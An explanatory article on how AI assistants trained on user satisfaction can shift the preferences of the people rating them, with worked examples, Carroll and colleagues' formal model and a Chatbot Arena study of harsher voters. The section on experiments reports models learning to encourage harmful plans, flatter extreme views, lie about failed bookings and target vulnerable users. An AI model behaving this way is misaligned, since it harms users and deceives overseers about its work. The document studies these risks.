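# How AI assistants change the preferences of the users who evaluate them

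## What does it mean for an assistant to change the standard it is judged by?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. The companies that build them depend on users to find out how well the assistants work. A user may press a thumbs-up button, pick the better of two replies or give a score from 0 to 10. A satisfaction rating is any such score, vote or stated approval. Companies watch these ratings to see whether a new version is better than the last, and they also train new models on human judgements of which replies are good.

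A user's rating of an assistant depends on both the replies and the standard she judges them by, meaning her beliefs, preferences and expectations. If she talks to the assistant every day for months, the conversations may change all of these. Her rating may then go up because the help got better, because her standard changed, or both.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a user called Alice. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied. The Alice who made the original request might be horrified.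 There is one outcome here and two verdicts on it, both from the same woman. (Why training on satisfaction would favour such behaviour is a separate matter.)

### Four things that can move

Another hypothetical user, Ruth, is writing her first novel. For three months she gives an assistant a chapter every week, asks for comments and rates the reply. Four things about Ruth could change in that time, and each would affect her ratings.

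Ruth's beliefs could change. Suppose the assistant keeps telling her that harsh criticism makes beginners give up, and she comes to believe it. She still wants to finish a good novel, but she now thinks gentle comments will help her do that, so she rates them higher. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to call this a change in her preferences when only her beliefs about the world have changed. They also point out that current techniques for learning what people want from their feedback do not separate preferences from beliefs. Their model therefore combines preferences, beliefs and emotions in a single "cognitive state", which covers anything in a person that affects how she evaluates what the system does.

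A change of taste goes deeper because it alters what Ruth values for its own sake. After a dozen warm replies, she may enjoy comfort more and care less about hearing what is wrong with chapter four, perhaps without deciding to or even noticing. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference broadly enough to cover such cases, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking.

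A user's standard also includes expectations, the level at which a reply counts as good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) calls this level the voter's acceptance threshold and separates it from the quality the voter perceives and the vote researchers can observe. If the threshold rises, an unchanged answer can fall below it. The voter may also start to read more closely and find more flaws in the same answer, which the paper also counts as a change in the judge. Both changes make ratings harsher, but a growing taste for comfort could be pushing Ruth's ratings up at the same time, so even steady ratings over three months would not prove that she had stayed the same.

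Finally, Ruth could start using the rating scale differently while her opinion of the replies stays the same. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then has an attack of renal colic, learns what terrible pain is like, and rates the same back pain at 3. In the same way, one dreadful reply from a rival product could lead Ruth to give a 7 to replies she used to rate 5.

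Health researchers call these effects response shift, which is a change in what a person's self-rating means. Vanier and colleagues describe three causes, in an account they trace to Sprangers and Schwartz. Recalibration is a change in the person's inner scale, as with the back pain. Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of the thing being rated matters to them, which is close to what happens when Ruth's tastes move. Reconceptualization is a change in what they take the thing to include, as when Ruth starts to count companionship as part of "help" with a novel. These causes are hard to tell apart in a real person. *Response shifting*, a review of qualitative health studies, found that changes in priorities and changes in concepts commonly occurred together.

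### The example in numbers

To see what a moving standard does to a rating, it helps to hold Ruth's beliefs, expectations and use of the scale still and let only her tastes move. Suppose an outside editor scores the assistant's replies from 0 to 10 on two features, candour and reassurance. The choice of features is not arbitrary, since users in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) were less satisfied with an objective AI persona than with flattering ones. Ruth's rating is the weighted sum of the two scores:

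rating = (weight on candour × candour) + (weight on reassurance × reassurance)

A rule like this, which assigns a number to each reply, is a simple reward function. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form for people who choose among recommended items, multiplying a user's preferences by an item's features. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar medical questionnaire. Patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points among the five by importance. The final score is the sum of the ratings, each weighted by its points, and researchers can repeat the questionnaire to see whether the weights have changed.

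The weights are harder to estimate for assistants. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences between people in how they weight the features of AI replies, but estimates for any one person were poorly reproducible when based on short histories. We couldn't infer Ruth's weights from a handful of ratings, but we can stipulate them because her example is made up.

On day 0 the replies score 6 for candour and 4 for reassurance. Ruth wants criticism, so she weights candour at 0.7 and reassurance at 0.3. Her rating is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4. By day 90 the replies score 3 for candour and 9 for reassurance, and her weights have swapped to 0.3 and 0.7. Her rating is now 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.2.

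The company sees a rise from 5.4 to 7.2. But there are two sets of replies and two sets of weights, which makes four possible ratings:

| | Day-0 replies (candour 6, reassurance 4) | Day-90 replies (candour 3, reassurance 9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Day-0 weights (0.7 and 0.3)** | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| **Day-90 weights (0.3 and 0.7)** | 4.6 | 7.2 |

Each row uses the same weights throughout, so only the replies change. The score falls from 5.4 to 4.8 in the top row and rises from 4.6 to 7.2 in the bottom row. So if someone asks Ruth on day 90 whether the assistant has improved, she will say it has improved enormously, and she will be right by her present weights.

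### Two ways to split the rise

It is hard to say how much of the 1.8-point rise comes from better service and how much from a changed standard, because there are two ways to calculate the split.

Ruth's rating rises by 1.8, from 5.4 to 7.2, but the shares attributed to service and to her new standard depend on which is changed first. If the replies change first, while Ruth keeps her old weights, the rating falls to 4.8, so service contributes −0.6. Changing the weights then raises it to 7.2, so the new standard contributes +2.4. If the weights change first, the rating falls to 4.6, so the new standard contributes −0.8. Changing the replies then raises it to 7.2, so service contributes +2.6. In the first order, the service got slightly worse and the new standard accounts for more than the whole rise, while in the second, the service got far better and the new standard held the rating back.

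Statisticians know this as the index number problem. It arises in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard tool for explaining why two groups differ in an average outcome, such as wages or hospital deaths. The tool divides the gap into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to differences in how those characteristics translate into outcomes, and the analyst has to pick one group as the reference. In its usual linear form, the tool multiplies features by weights, as in Ruth's arithmetic.

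*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion in real data. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when women were the reference and took 0.7 points off it when men were, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, the ordinary linear method gave at least one reversal of sign in 27, but only 2 of those were significant at the 5% level. Clear-cut reversals were more common with flexible machine-learning models.

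Averaging the two answers gives Ruth +1.0 for service and +0.8 for the changed standard. That looks reasonable, but it hides the fact that the replies got worse by the weights she started with. Quintero and colleagues object to averaging for this reason and recommend that analysts always report both splits.

The two splits disagree because part of the change depends on both causes together. Changing only the replies would lower the rating by 0.6, and changing only Ruth would lower it by 0.8. Changing both raises it by 1.8, so the combination adds 3.2 points. The rating rises only because the replies and the reader moved in the same direction. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares this joint effect to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A two-part split attributes the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient was added last.

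Economists face a similar difficulty when they measure whether people have become better off while their tastes were changing. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Demand Instability* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2021) holds one set of preferences fixed, by default the final one, and compares the options people had at each date, rather than comparing raw satisfaction before and after the change. In Ruth's table, that means comparing numbers only within a row, so never 5.4 with 7.2. The default uses the bottom row, which gives a gain of 2.6. That may be a sensible convention when tastes change because people have aged or because of a pandemic. It is much less safe when the product being evaluated may itself have changed people's tastes, since it could then score well by making them like it.

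### The rating nobody can collect

The company has only two of the table's four numbers on file, 5.4 and 7.2. It could get something close to the 4.6 by showing Ruth the old replies again on day 90, although she might remember them. But it can't measure the 4.8, which is the rating Ruth would have given on day 0 to replies the assistant wrote three months later, because her standard has changed by the time those replies exist. On day 90 she can try to imagine how she would have rated them, but she will still be relying on her present beliefs and tastes.

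This is a problem because a company needs the 4.8 to learn that the service declined by Ruth's original standard. In their work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues built a measure of preference change around this quantity. It scores the items a user chose by the user's new preferences and by a set of comparison preferences, then adds up the differences. For Ruth's day-90 replies, with her starting weights as the comparison, the difference is 7.2 − 4.8 = 2.4. They tested the measure on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. For real people, the score under the original preferences has to be estimated.

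### Why the 7.2 is sincere

Ruth's rating is still an honest report of what she thinks. A dishonest rater hides their real opinion, perhaps to please the company or to get through a survey, and anonymity or a better incentive might bring it out. Ruth has no other opinion to bring out. Nor is she being careless. If she clicked roughly at random, her errors would tend to cancel over many ratings, but if she were asked fifty times on day 90, her average would still settle at 7.2. Vanier and colleagues make the same point about patients, arguing that response shift is not measurement error because it is systematic. The usual remedies for bad survey data therefore don't work here.

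### What would have happened anyway

A preference shift is any change over time in what a person wants or in how much weight she gives to different things. Ruth's weight on reassurance has shifted by 0.4, but the example so far doesn't show why. If four literary agents turned her down during those three months, she might have wanted more comfort and less criticism even if she had never used the assistant. The natural shift is the part of the change that would have happened without the assistant, and the induced shift is the rest.

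Suppose that without the assistant Ruth's weights would have drifted to 0.5 each. Half of the 0.4 change is then natural and half is induced. Her counterfactual self, the person she would be on day 90 had she not used the assistant, would give the old replies 5.0 and the new ones 6.0. The counterfactual Ruth and the actual Ruth of day 90 agree that the replies improved, but the first rates the improvement at 1.0 and the second at 2.6. The Ruth of day 0 thinks the replies got worse.

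Measuring a change in a user's standard requires a baseline, which is the standard that a later one is compared against. The simplest baseline is the user's standard before first using the assistant. Carroll and colleagues tried this approach for recommender systems and called it very crude, because it flags every change as suspect, even though people often change their minds for ordinary reasons. A change caused by the assistant isn't necessarily bad either. A good writing teacher also changes what her students want from criticism, and Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation.

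The counterfactual self is hard to define because "without the assistant" can mean different things. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare a system with one that always does nothing. The earlier recommender work started from an ideal, a user who could see all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed, and approximated it with a recommender that showed items at random. For Ruth, the alternative might be a different assistant, a writing group, or nobody. The writing group might well have made her keener on criticism than she was at the start. The shift induced by the assistant would then be larger than the total change in her weights.

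## Why would training on user satisfaction reward changing the user?

An assistant can raise its future ratings by giving a user more of what she wants, or by changing what she wants into something easier to supply. Training based only on ratings rewards both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, later built a mathematical model of the problem. They illustrate it informally with the story of Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about health instead of helping her eat well.

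Training can reward an assistant for changing its users even if it has no intention of doing so. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many behaviours, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that scored well. If remarks that change a user's taste tend to lead to higher scores later, training will make them more common, as it would any other remarks that raise scores. The higher scores need not come from greater satisfaction. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a system as having an incentive for any behaviour that raises its reward in training, and gives the example of a recommender system that makes people more predictable, which can help to keep them engaged.

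### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually rests on a Markov decision process, a model of a system that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the move. The same reward function does the scoring throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it vary. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

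M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

In the case of Ruth and her novel, the symbols mean the following:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as the draft so far and the conversation about it. The state at step t is sₜ.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the user can be in, and θ stands for any one of them. Ruth with her day-0 weights is one θ, and Ruth with her day-90 weights is another.
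- A is the set of actions open to the system, here the replies it could send.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the user, given their present states and the system's action.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a user in cognitive state θ would give to action aₜ and its result. There is one such function for every θ.

Because θ appears inside T, a reply can alter both the draft and Ruth. And because each θ has its own reward function, the same reply can receive several scores, so someone has to decide which ones to add up. A common choice is to let the user judge each step as she is at that step:

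U_RT = the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) from t = 0 to t = H − 1

RT stands for "real-time", and H is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time comes very close to optimising this objective, since each click comes from the person as she is at that moment. The objective is one of eight candidates in the paper, and choosing between them means deciding which version of the person should judge the system.

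Carroll and colleagues argue that a single reward function that treats Ruth's cognitive state as one more fact about the world would not avoid the choice of whose judgement counts. If the function scores each step by her current θ, it is the same as the real-time objective, and any other way of scoring still requires the engineer to make that choice. Separate reward functions also make it possible to write down what a person thinks today of a future in which someone has manipulated her and she is happy about it.

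### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that always does nothing. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and π₀ is the policy of never acting. Under π₀ the user may still change, and the probabilities of the different paths her cognitive states could take make up her natural reward evolution. If ξ^θ stands for such a path, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, then a policy influences the user when

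P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π₀).

This is the formal version of an induced shift. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the user in this sense. The definition applies whether or not the influence is good.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The central example has a user called Bob and a system with two options at each step. It can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. The appendix spells out the payoffs in a twin example with the same mathematics, and for Bob they come to this:

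| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob's score** | 10 | −100 |
| **Influenced Bob's score** | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the material, even in a future where he believes it. Influenced Bob always wants to see it.

Suppose the system maximises the real-time score. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first push costs 100. That push changes him, and he scores the next one at +100, and the one after that. Over H steps, constant pushing earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H:

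| Horizon (steps) | Always do nothing | Always push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best-scoring policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. Natural Bob would score three pushes at −300, and influenced Bob would score them at +300. The table shows 100 because natural Bob scores the first push and influenced Bob scores the other two. With each extra step, natural Bob scores a smaller share of the pushes.

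One could object that natural Bob's −100 is too mild. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should object in proportion to how long it would last, and then the push would never raise the real-time score. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could raise his numbers in the same way, and natural Bob could then strengthen his objection again, without end. The real-time score only makes sense if numbers from different selves are on a common scale, and nothing in the model guarantees that.

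They also describe a case where pushing a user earns more reward only because it makes her a more generous rater. In her original state, she scores inaction at 5 and a push at 0. After a push, she scores inaction at 25 and a further push at 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but three rounds of inaction earn 15 and three pushes earn 0 + 20 + 20 = 40, so the real-time objective favours pushing.

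In a parallel example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once energised. Many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana, even though the numbers are the same in both cases. So the arithmetic can show that an objective rewards influence, but not whether the influence is welcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this model, argues that alignment stays underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

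### The general result

Theorem 1 extends the argument beyond one set of payoffs. It covers a finite setting with two cognitive states, an original θ₀ and a changed θ₁, in which nothing happens by chance. The user moves from θ₀ to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular influence action, and she can never move back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time score per step, over an endless run, of a policy π that starts with the world in state s and the user in state θ. If there is a policy π for which

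r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. Here s₀ is the starting state of the world, s₁ is its state just after the influence action, ε is some positive number, and the maximum runs over all policies π′ that leave the user unchanged. In words, if the system could keep the changed user more satisfied on average than it could ever keep the original one, then with a long enough horizon it pays to change her.

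The proof works because the cost of changing someone is paid once. Reaching the point of influence takes a fixed number of steps, and however badly those go, their effect on a long-run average shrinks to nothing. The advantage afterwards is more than ε per step, so over h steps it grows to more than ε × h and eventually outweighs any fixed cost. (Strictly, Bob falls outside the theorem, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing, but his case follows the same arithmetic.)

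Ruth's ratings give an example of what "long enough" might mean. Suppose the assistant can send only the candid kind of reply from day 0 or the reassuring kind from day 90, and that twelve reassuring replies in a row permanently change her weights. With her original weights, she rates a candid reply at 5.4 and a reassuring one at 4.8, so the assistant loses 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 points over the twelve replies. After that, she rates reassuring replies at 7.2, which is 1.8 more than the assistant could get from her before, so it recovers the loss after four more replies. Training therefore rewards changing her only if it adds up at least her next 17 ratings.

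The theorem doesn't establish whether the advantage exists for real people or how large it is. If changing Ruth's tastes made her harder to please, the same reasoning would give the assistant a reason to leave them alone.

### Why a short horizon is no complete cure

Carroll and colleagues accept that making the system short-sighted helps limit its influence on users in some cases. But they find that changing the horizon affects this influence in three ways, some of which increase it and some of which reduce it.

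A longer horizon lets training reward more kinds of influence. If changing Ruth takes twelve replies, a system trained on three-reply episodes can't finish changing her within an episode, so training can't reward the change. A longer horizon also gives influence time to make up for the reward it loses at first, as it does with Bob from the third step. Both effects are reasons to keep the horizon short.

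A longer horizon also makes the system account for harms that arrive late. In the paper's example, a misleading clickbait headline gets a better immediate response than ordinary news, but the user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and responds less well to everything that follows. A system that optimizes only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time it faces a trusting user. One that optimizes further ahead would account for the loss of trust and mostly choose ordinary news. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also increase the reward for other strategies, and they describe a hypothetical recommender that gives up clickbait but learns to form addictive habits.

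The safe horizons may not form a single range either. In one of their constructed examples, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but unprofitable from 2 to 5, the best policy from 6 to 15, and unprofitable again from 16 onwards. They don't expect many real cases to alternate like this, but a developer who finds no incentive for influence at one horizon can't assume there is none at another.

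It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked videos one at a time, but it chose each one by how long it predicted the whole viewing session would last. If a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the same behaviour as one that plans the whole session. Its effective horizon is then the period the metric covers. Similarly, an assistant that only chooses its next reply has an effective horizon of a month if training rewards its replies when the user is still subscribed a month later.

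### Rating a conversation after it is over

The timing of a rating also matters. If Ruth presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply, she judges each one by the preferences she has at that moment, as in the real-time objective. If she rates the whole conversation at the end, she judges every reply, including those that changed her preferences, by the preferences she ends up with. In the formula, her final cognitive state, θ_H, replaces θₜ at every step.

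It makes sense to ask users at the end, because people often understand what they wanted only after they have seen the result. But in Bob's case, this leaves out natural Bob's rating of −100, which was the only thing that counted against influencing him. Suppose the system acts only once. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he ends up influenced and rates that action 100. If it does nothing, he ends up in his natural state and rates that 10. The system therefore scores higher by changing him, even with a horizon of 1.

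Carroll and colleagues think reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on human judgements, resembles this. People read complete replies and choose the better one. Every word of a reply could in principle sway the reader before she compares it with the other, so flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission can help a reply win. They admit that calling this influence a change of preferences stretches the term. If paid annotators supply the judgements, training rewards swaying the annotator for the few minutes the comparison takes. It doesn't directly reward the model's effect on a later user's tastes over three months.

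### What happened when researchers tried it

In 2024 these incentives were still mostly theoretical for language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested them in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising.

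The researchers tested four situations. Users in a therapy-like chat wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use or theft, and the assistant learned to encourage those plans. Users with political questions rewarded agreement, and the assistant learned to agree even with extreme views. In a booking task, the software returned an error that the user could not see, and the assistant learned to report success or to talk the user out of the trip. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training, and the researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

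The assistant could also learn to harm only the users who would reward it. In one version of the therapy chat, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave those users harmful encouragement and treated the rest properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected this. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it stopped the lies and left the assistant steering people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

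This is good evidence that training on ratings can select for behaviour that wins ratings at the user's expense, but weaker evidence that it selects for changing the user's standard. The simulated therapy users wanted encouragement from the start, the political users already held their views, and the booking users kept their standards but didn't know what had happened. Only the advice setting comes close to Bob's case, because a user who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also found no significant increase in harm with horizons of up to ten steps compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. The experiments therefore leave the prediction about long horizons open.

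Later work has added evidence from real users, though on a milder problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models that developers trained to attract more "love" reactions. Users tended to leave that reaction at the end of a conversation, and the models learned to end conversations. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% under moderate training and 2.8% under aggressive training, and both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The aggressively trained model sometimes said "Bye!" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. These results show that training reinforced a behavior that was merely correlated with approval, but they don't show that users' preferences changed.

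*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studies models competing for the approval of simulated audiences, raises the broader worry that such models could come to shape the preferences people use to judge them. It leaves tests with real human feedback to future work, but suggests the results might be milder because real people can draw on knowledge from outside the conversation and penalise a model for making things up.

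### Influence that nobody aimed at

An assistant can also change its users when training gave it no reward for doing so. Suppose a company trains a writing assistant only to correct grammar, using a fixed set of marked-up sentences. After three months with it, a user might come to care a great deal about commas, but that change would be a side effect, because her preferences never affected the assistant's reward.

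The formal definition of an influence incentive includes side effects of this kind, because it requires only that the best-scoring policies change the user. Carroll and colleagues chose this breadth because accidental influence can do harm too. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues used a narrower definition, under which a system has an incentive to control something only if controlling it is a way to score better. The narrower definition is the one to use when asking whether training selected for the influence. The user may not notice any difference, but the developer needs to know whether it did, because changing the objective removes a reward for influence and may leave a side effect unchanged.

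Comparing a model before and after training on ratings helps show whether the training caused its harmful behavior. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, the original model behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of the advice cases, so the harmful habits must have come from the training. The model's explanations of its behavior are a poor guide, because when the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being.

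Influence can also build up during use, without further training. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges her distress and offers a plausible reading of events, and no reviewer would object to any of them. But the replies affect how she sees the next quarrel, and so what she asks next time. If the assistant has a memory, it can also keep the explanations she accepted and build on them. After some weeks her view may have hardened, although neither she nor the developer intended it.

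A loop like this makes requests hard to interpret. When Ruth asks for gentler comments in week eight, the company may record that as her preference and act on it. The request may well be sincere, but it may also be partly a result of the replies she received in weeks one to seven. Li and colleagues compare this to research on media use, where people choose what to watch based on their interests, and what they watch then changes those interests. They present the loop for assistants as a hypothesis and note that such loops don't always escalate. Other people, outside events or a later reply can interrupt them.

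### How far the models apply to real assistants

Bob's example has one state of the world and two states of mind, and every payoff is known. Carroll and colleagues present such examples as proofs that an objective can fail, and one example is enough to prove that. The examples don't show how often real assistants meet the conditions. Nobody has a table of payoffs for an actual user, and it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean for an assistant when someone has just asked it a question.

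The model's objectives also match actual training methods only loosely. The match depends on the conversation revealing enough about the user's state of mind, on different people changing in similar ways, and on training that covers the range of users the system will serve. Where these conditions fail, the system learns from a blend of many people's judgements at different times. According to the paper, this blend would almost certainly still reward some influence, in ways that are harder to predict, but that is an informed judgement that the theorem doesn't prove.

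The argument is strongest for a company that trains on its users' own later behaviour, such as ratings after months of use, renewed subscriptions or return visits. A system could learn to change Ruth without training on her, by picking up the pattern from thousands of earlier users who responded as she does. The argument is weaker for a company that trains on paid annotators' verdicts on single replies. That company may still end up with an assistant that flatters, since annotators may prefer a flattering reply. But any change in Ruth after three months of flattery would be a side effect that the annotators' verdicts didn't measure.

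## Do people judge the same AI answers differently as they gain experience?

In a study of more than a million votes, voters became steadily harsher over about fifteen months toward AI models that had not changed. Their standards rose even though training can reward an assistant for making its users easier to please.

### Satisfaction as a comparison

Marketing researchers have long treated satisfaction as the result of comparing an experience with what a person expected. *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (Oliver, 1980) modelled it as a function of both the expectation and how far the experience differed from it, and tested the model on people's views of a flu inoculation. This became expectation-confirmation theory. In the theory, buyers adjust their attitude to a product after using it. They are pleased if it does better than they expected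 and disappointed if it does worse, so a mediocre product can satisfy people who expected little. *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, an overview from Newcastle University, gives the example of early versions of Windows, which were unstable but which many people found very useful because they had no settled idea of how stable a computer should be.

The same overview describes a weakness in the theory, which treats a person's expectation as roughly constant once formed. In practice, expectations change with time and experience. According to adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, people judge a thing against an average of the comparable things they have met before. Suppose someone has read three AI answers with qualities of 4, 5 and 6. Her average is 5, so an answer of quality 6 seems good to her. She then reads three answers of quality 8. Her average is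 now 6.5, and another answer of quality 6 seems poor. The average covers the whole category, so a better product from one company can lower her opinion of a product she already uses from another.

### The same models, month after month

Testing this on AI requires people to judge an unchanged model over a long period without knowing which model it is. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, met these conditions by accident. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

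Chen and colleagues selected 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, covering 2,231 pairs. Each version was either a dated snapshot that its company publishes as unchanging or a model whose finished weights anyone could download. The researchers compared votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other dates, so the arrival of better models on the site could not by itself produce a trend.

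For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose between the two periods in all fourteen pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Those fourteen pairs are a useful check because most pairs didn't last long. The year 2024 accounts for 92% of the votes, and the typical vote concerned a pair that stayed on the site for about two months. The monthly figure is therefore pieced together from many short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month, so the direction of the change is more certain than its speed.

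### A higher bar or a different taste?

Chen and colleagues' model of a vote shows what such a rise could mean. The voter sees the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and her acceptance threshold is r. She votes "both are bad" when

max(q_a, q_b) < r,

and otherwise she votes for the better answer. Suppose she sees the two answers as a 5 and a 6, and her threshold is 5.5. She votes for the second answer. If her threshold rises to 6.5, she rejects both, although she still thinks the second is better. She would also reject both if her threshold stayed at 5.5 but closer reading brought the answers down to a 4 and a 5. The vote is the same in either case, so the data can't separate a higher threshold from closer reading.

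The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties hardly changed. When voters picked a winner, they chose the model with the better overall record on the site about two thirds of the time. In 2024 that proportion showed no trend, with an estimated change of 0.00 points a month, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.91 points a month. If voters had simply become careless, that proportion should have fallen towards half.

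This looks more like voters raising their standards than changing their tastes. If many voters' tastes had shifted as Ruth's did, different models could have started to win. But the evidence for a stable ranking comes mostly from 2024. During 2023, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, though that figure is based on few votes and a small set of early models. An overall share can also stay flat while individual pairs move in opposite directions.

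### Rival explanations

Even with the models fixed, the answers could have got worse for reasons that had nothing to do with the voters' standards. People might have asked harder questions, companies might have changed the settings under which a fixed model ran, and the website might have changed in a way that encouraged rejections. A different crowd might also have turned up to vote. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility:

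| Possible cause | Test | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| None excluded | Main comparison | 1.71 |
| Harder questions | Adjust for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Harder questions | Use only easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Changed settings | Use only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the site | Compare votes only between one page change and the next | 1.03 |
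| A surge of traffic in the last week | Leave that week out | 1.56 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter with herself | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter with herself on the same pair | 2.30 |

The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the main analysis and statistically significant in 27. Several of the strictest tests reduce it to between 1.0 and 1.3 points a month, but none brings it close to zero. Some of the headline figure may therefore come from something other than the voters, although these tests also cover different models and months.

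Prompts are the hardest cause to rule out, because the public record of votes doesn't include the text of the questions or answers. The features the researchers could measure explained only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. They then assumed that unmeasured features of the prompts biased the trend as strongly as the measured ones did. Under that assumption, a rise of 0.98 points a month would remain if all the features together could explain 10% of the variation, and the trend would disappear if they could explain 23%. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because someone who has used chatbots for a year may well ask trickier questions in ways that a difficulty tag misses.

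### Old voters and newcomers

Earlier research on online reviews often attributed falling ratings to a change in who was rating, since early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones. On Arena, the same voters also became harsher. This result comes from comparing earlier and later votes from the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, which made up only 6% of all identifiers but accounted for 29% of the votes.

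Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. When comparing the same pair of models, a voter's first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that the voter arrived. Later arrivals seem to have started with higher standards, perhaps from using other AI products, though they may also have been different kinds of people. There is some doubt about who was a newcomer, because the site derived voters' identifiers from their network addresses. Several people in an office can share an address, and a regular voter who gets a new one looks like a newcomer.

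People with more experience on the site also voted more harshly. Among votes cast in the same calendar month, those from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be rejections. But people choose how often to vote, so voting experience may not be what made them harsher.

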